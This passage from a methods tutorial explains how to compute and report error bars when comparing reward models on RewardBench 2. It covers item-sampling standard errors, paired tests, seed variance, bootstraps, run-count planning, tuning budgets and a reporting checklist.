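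To explain the gap, the team has to name a setting and a value, then show in a training run that the change closes it. They could retrain with a constant learning rate on the same five seeds. If the mean rises from 67.3 to about 69.5, the schedule explains most of the shortfall. That wouldn't prove the developer used a constant rate, because another change might raise the score just as much. If the mean stays near 67.3, the team can rule out that schedule and test the next candidate.

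Trying many settings once each and stopping at the first that reaches 69.7 would not be a fair test. With an SD of 1.1, the best of nine runs averages 1.6 points above the mean even if the settings make no difference, so the team would be repeating the selection that may have produced the published score. If a search finds a promising setting, the team should retrain at that setting with new seeds and exclude the original run from the average.

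## How to report variance and compare two reward models

Most published comparisons test only two checkpoints, whereas retraining with new seeds tests a recipe. A developer choosing a reward model to download only needs to know which checkpoint is better. Because both sets of weights are fixed, the main uncertainty in that comparison is item-sampling error. To claim that a recipe is better is to predict what will happen when someone trains again, so the error bar must also include training variance.

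### Error bars for one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an endless supply of similar questions. The standard error is the SD of the accuracy over many such samples. For $n$ independent items that a model gets either right or wrong, with accuracy $p$,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A reward model's score of 40% on the 160 prompts in Precise Instruction Following has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/160}$, or 3.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 32% to 48%.

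The overall score on RewardBench 2 is the plain average of six category scores, so its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 + \dots + \text{SE}_6^2}.$$

The table applies both formulas to Ai2's best 8-billion-weight reward model, using the category scores that Malik and colleagues report.

| Category | Prompts | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
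| Factuality | 475 | 74.3 | 2.0 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 44.4 | 3.9 |
| Math | 183 | 61.7 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 450 | 89.6 | 1.4 |
| Focus | 495 | 90.7 | 1.3 |
| Ties | 102 | 76.4 | about 4.2 |
| Overall | 1,865 | 72.8 | 1.2 |

The three smallest categories contribute about 85% of the overall variance. The figure for Ties is approximate because its scoring rule gives partial credit, and Miller points out that the formula tends to overstate the error in that case.

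The formula also assumes that items are independent. When questions come in related groups, such as one maths problem translated into several languages, Miller recommends a larger, clustered standard error. On MGSM, which contains such translations, the clustered error for one model was 1.9 times the simple one. The same problem arises if a team splits each four-answer prompt in RewardBench 2 into three preference pairs and counts them as independent. The three pairs share a chosen answer, and if their results have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is $\sqrt{1+2\times0.5} \approx 1.4$ times the simple one.

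### Comparing two checkpoints on the same items

Suppose reward model A gets 72% of 1,000 preference pairs right and B gets 75%. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap (69.2 to 74.8 and 72.3 to 77.7). If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.42^2+1.37^2}$, or 2.0 points, so a 3-point lead looks like it could be chance.

But both models ranked the same pairs, and the separate intervals ignore this. A paired comparison counts how often the models agreed.

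| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 670 | 50 |
| A wrong | 80 | 200 |

On 870 pairs the models had the same result, so those pairs add nothing to the difference. The lead comes entirely from the 130 disagreements, of which B won 80 and A won 50. With $b$ and $c$ for those two counts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 1.1 \text{ points},$$

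and the 95% interval for B's lead is 0.8 to 5.2 points. If the models were equally good, 130 disagreements would split at least this unevenly only about one time in 100.

Pairing helps because an unusually hard sample of items lowers both scores together, leaving the difference largely unchanged. In general,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B},$$

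where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results across items. At a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his own formula gives a half.) For RewardBench 2, a team would calculate the paired error within each category and then combine the six as before.

Readers who have only two published scores can't do this calculation, because it needs each model's result on every item. They can instead use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), based on more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If the rule holds for reward models, two that score around 73 on RewardBench 2 must differ by about 2.4 points before item-sampling error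 is an unlikely explanation for the gap. No two adjacent models in Malik and colleagues' table of leading models differ by that much.

A paired test can show that two checkpoints differ, but not that their training recipes do. On Safety, *ActiveUltraFeedback* found an SD of 3.6 points between seeds, so the difference between two runs of that recipe has an SD of 5.1 points. If two runs disagree on 12% of the 450 prompts, any gap above 3.2 points is significant in a paired test. About half of all pairs of seeds would exceed that gap, and the test would correctly detect a difference between the checkpoints even though the recipe is identical.

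### Comparing two recipes over several runs

To compare recipes, a team trains each one with several seeds. Suppose five runs of recipe A score 68.1, 69.6, 67.4, 69.0 and 68.4 on RewardBench 2, and five runs of recipe B score 71.2, 69.9, 72.0, 70.4 and 71.5. The means are 68.5 and 71.0, and both standard deviations are about 0.8.

For a recipe with $k$ runs, a mean of $\bar x$ and an SD of $s$, the 95% t-interval is

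$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

With five runs, $t$ is 2.78, so recipe A's interval is 67.5 to 69.5. The standard error of the difference between the recipes is $\sqrt{s_A^2/5+s_B^2/5}$, or 0.53 points, and $t$ is 2.31 because ten runs now contribute to the estimated SD. Recipe B leads by 2.5 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.7.

This interval covers new training runs scored on the same 1,865 prompts. More runs would narrow it, but they would not show how the recipes compare on other prompts. To see why, write the result of run $r$ on item $i$ as

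$$y_{ri} = \mu + a_r + b_i + e_{ri},$$

where $a_r$ is how good the run is overall, $b_i$ is how easy the item is for this recipe, and $e_{ri}$ is whatever remains. The variance of the average over $k$ runs and $n$ items is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{kn}.$$

The middle term doesn't contain $k$, so adding runs doesn't reduce it. If every run of a recipe fails the same hard prompts, a hundred more runs will fail them too, and the average will still depend on how many such prompts the benchmark happens to include.

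Averaging over runs reduces the part of the item error that differs from run to run. Miller analyzes a similar case, in which a language model answers each question several times. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. Runs of one reward-model recipe probably agree with each other more often than the answers in Miller's example, so averaging over them would reduce the variance less.

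Wang found that in paired comparisons of language models, generating the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so sampling several answers per question is a very effective way to reduce the noise. An ordinary reward model doesn't generate answers. Its closest equivalent is the variation between training runs, and Wang's measurements don't show how large that is.

To account for the choice of test items when comparing recipes A and B, the team averages each recipe's results on each item over its five runs, then calculates a paired standard error from those averages. Suppose it is 0.7 points. Adding its variance to the run-to-run variance gives a total standard error of $\sqrt{0.53^2+0.7^2}$, or 0.88 points, and the interval for B's lead on similar prompts widens to between 0.7 and 4.3 points. This interval is slightly too wide because the item averages still contain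 a little run-to-run noise.

A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, can handle both sources at once:

1. For each recipe, draw five of its five runs at random, allowing repeats.
2. In each category, draw as many prompts as it contains, again allowing repeats, and use the same prompts for both recipes.
3. Recalculate both overall scores and their difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

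Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average, but it is convenient here because of the two-way design and the unusual scoring of Ties. With only five runs per recipe, however, resampling the runs understates their variance by a fifth and ignores the uncertainty in the estimated SD. This makes the training part of the interval about a quarter narrower than the t-interval, so a team with few runs should report the t-interval as well.

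### How many runs are enough

A team can estimate the number of runs before training anything. Let $\sigma$ be the SD between runs and $\delta$ the smallest gain worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of finding a gain of that size at the 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

$$n \approx 2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The table uses the SD of 1.1 points from *ActiveUltraFeedback* and the two ends of its 95% interval.

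| True SD between runs | Gain of 0.5 points | Gain of 1 point | Gain of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 31 | 8 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 76 | 19 | 5 |
| 3.2 | 643 | 161 | 41 |

Because the SD is estimated, a team needs one or two extra runs per recipe. At an SD of 1.1, that makes about 20 runs per recipe to detect a 1-point gain and six to detect a 2-point gain. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of runs. With five runs per recipe, a team can reliably detect a gain of about 2.2 points, and with three runs, a gain of about 3.4 points.

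Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this calculation for their Greek chatbots, using an SD of 4.4 points and a 90% chance of detection. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. They could not run that many seeds in either case.

The team should fix the number of runs in advance. If it keeps adding seeds until the difference becomes significant, it will find false gains more than 5% of the time. The formula also leaves out item-sampling error. If that part of the standard error is 0.6 points, the team can't establish a gain of less than about 1.2 points on new prompts, even with unlimited runs.

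### Reporting the tuning budget

Repeating the final recipe doesn't show how much searching went into finding it. *Show Your Work* (2019) addresses this by estimating the best score that a developer can expect after $n$ tuning trials, for each value of $n$. Sort the scores of $N$ completed trials from lowest to highest, $v_1$ to $v_N$. If each new trial were a random draw from these scores, allowing repeats, the expected best of $n$ would be

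$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and found that it tends to be too low. An unbiased alternative averages the best score over every set of $n$ different trials. The next table shows this unbiased estimate for two groups of ten runs from the RewardBench 2 sweep.

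| Number of trials | Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu mix | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 72.1 |
| 3 | 61.4 | 72.5 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 72.7 |
| 10 | 63.5 | 72.8 |

These curves are only illustrative, since Malik and colleagues chose their settings from a grid rather than at random. Two trials bring the Llama reward model within 0.7 points of its best score, while the Tulu one is still 3.1 points short. Tuning the Tulu model ten times instead of once adds 5.5 points on average. A paper that tuned its own method ten times and ran the baseline once could report a gain of that size even if the two methods were equally good. Comparing the curves at the same number of trials avoids this. In the case studies in *Show Your Work*, the best method depended on the budget.

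For the Tulu runs at ten trials, the original formula gives 62.7 instead of 63.5, so its bias can be as large as a gain a paper might report. However, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. One likely reason is that a bias shared by both models partly cancels in a comparison, whereas a noisier estimate can reverse their order. For a comparison at an equal budget, either formula is fine if the paper names it.

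### Saying what the error bar covers

An SD is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what changed between the runs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* and *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (also known as *Auto-Rubric*; Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) both report SDs over five runs on RewardBench 2, but *Auto-Rubric* reports them for language-model judges that need no training.

| What changed between the five runs | SD on RewardBench 2 |
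|---|---|
| The judge's random sampling (Qwen3-32B without rubrics) | 0.15 |
| The preference data for writing rubrics, and the judge's sampling (Qwen3-32B with rubrics) | 0.35 |
| The training seed (*ActiveUltraFeedback*, 8B reward model) | 1.1 |

The smallest SD is low partly because the judge's decision on each prompt is the majority of ten votes. None of the three SDs includes the error from the choice of prompts. For the judge with rubrics, which gets about 82% of the prompts right, this item-sampling error alone is 0.9 points. Xie and colleagues rightly conclude that their gain of 6.5 points is far larger than the variation between their runs. But the SDs of 0.35 and 1.1 come from different experiments, so we can't conclude from them that judges are three times as stable as trained reward models.

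The main results table in the same paper also mixes two averaging rules. The 82.3 for the judge with rubrics is the percentage of all prompts it got right, while the plain average of its category scores is 79.4. ArmoRM's 66.5 is a plain average of category scores, and its percentage over all prompts would be 70.6. The choice of rule changes these scores by 2.9 and 4.1 points, both more than any of the SDs above.

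A paper should state which factors its error bars capture, how they were calculated, and whether they show the SD or the standard error of the mean, according to the author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). If five runs have an SD of 1.1, the standard error is 0.5, so a reader who mistakes an unlabelled "± 0.5" for the SD could think the recipe is more than twice as stable as it is.

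The measured variance also depends on which sources of randomness change between runs. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that random initial weights caused only a small part of the variance in deep-learning results, much less than the split between training and test data. The paper recommends varying as many sources as possible at once. For a reward model, each run could have new head weights, a new data order and a new split between training and validation pairs. This takes no more runs than varying the head alone, though it can't show which source matters most. The paper also favors several random test splits over one fixed test set. A public benchmark has a fixed test set, so resampling its items has to serve as a substitute.

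### When repeated runs cost too much

Few teams have enough compute for 20 runs per recipe. Based on Malik and colleagues' figures, running two recipes 20 times each would take 2,560 GPU-hours per epoch with 8-billion-weight models and 51,200 with 70-billion-weight models.

But many teams already train that many models and use the runs for tuning. A sweep of 120 small reward models takes at least 7,680 GPU-hours, while training two recipes with five seeds each takes 640. Dropping ten of the 120 settings would free enough compute for the repeats. Even a little repetition can change a paper's conclusions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that one more training run invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

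Teams that can't repeat the full training have cheaper options, each of which leaves something out:

- **Borrow an SD from a smaller model or an earlier recipe.** This is reasonable for planning but risky as evidence, because the SD depends on the benchmark as well as the recipe. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, found that small language models differing only in their pretraining seeds varied noticeably more on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge than on other benchmarks.
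- **Repeat only the baseline.** If five baseline runs have an SD of 1.1 and the new recipe has the same SD, a single new run must beat their mean by $2.78\times1.1\times\sqrt{1+1/5}$, or about 3.3 points. One run can therefore support a claim of a large gain, provided that it is not the best of several.
- **Average over neighbouring checkpoints.** Wang compared two training runs on a coding benchmark of 500 problems. Averaging each problem's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors, without any retraining. But all the checkpoints of a run share its seed, so this says nothing about how another run would turn out.
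- **Retrain only the head on a frozen model.** This costs very little, but it misses the variation that arises when the rest of the weights change.
- **Score on more items.** Adding a second benchmark is cheap. It reduces item-sampling error and leaves training variance as it was.

A team that can train only once can still publish a sound result if it limits its claim to the checkpoint it trained. A paired test and released weights are enough to support the claim that this checkpoint beats another reward model on the benchmark. One run is not enough evidence that the training recipe is better, even when repeated runs are too expensive.

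### A reporting checklist

The right-hand column fills in the checklist for the invented comparison of recipes A and B.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | Recipe B produces better reward models than recipe A |
| Training settings | Both recipes: 80,000 pairs, one epoch, 625 steps, batches of 128; peak rate $3\times10^{-6}$, 30 warmup steps, then linear to zero; all weights trained |
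| Tuning | Three learning rates per recipe, one run each, chosen on 500 separate pairs; tuning runs excluded from the results |
| Runs | Five per recipe, a number fixed in advance; none left out |
| What varied | Head weights and data order; no dropout |
| Scores | A: mean 68.5, SD 0.8. B: mean 71.0, SD 0.8 |
| Difference | 2.5 points; 95% t-interval over runs 1.3 to 3.7; over runs and prompts 0.7 to 4.3 |
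| Test items | All 1,865 prompts of RewardBench 2; plain average of six categories |
| Scoring software | Library version, batch size 8, bfloat16, the base model's own chat template |
| Released files | Weights, training logs and the score of every answer for all ten runs |

In an abstract, you can report this in one sentence: "Over five training runs each, recipe B scored 2.5 points higher than recipe A on RewardBench 2 (95% interval over runs: 1.3 to 3.7)."
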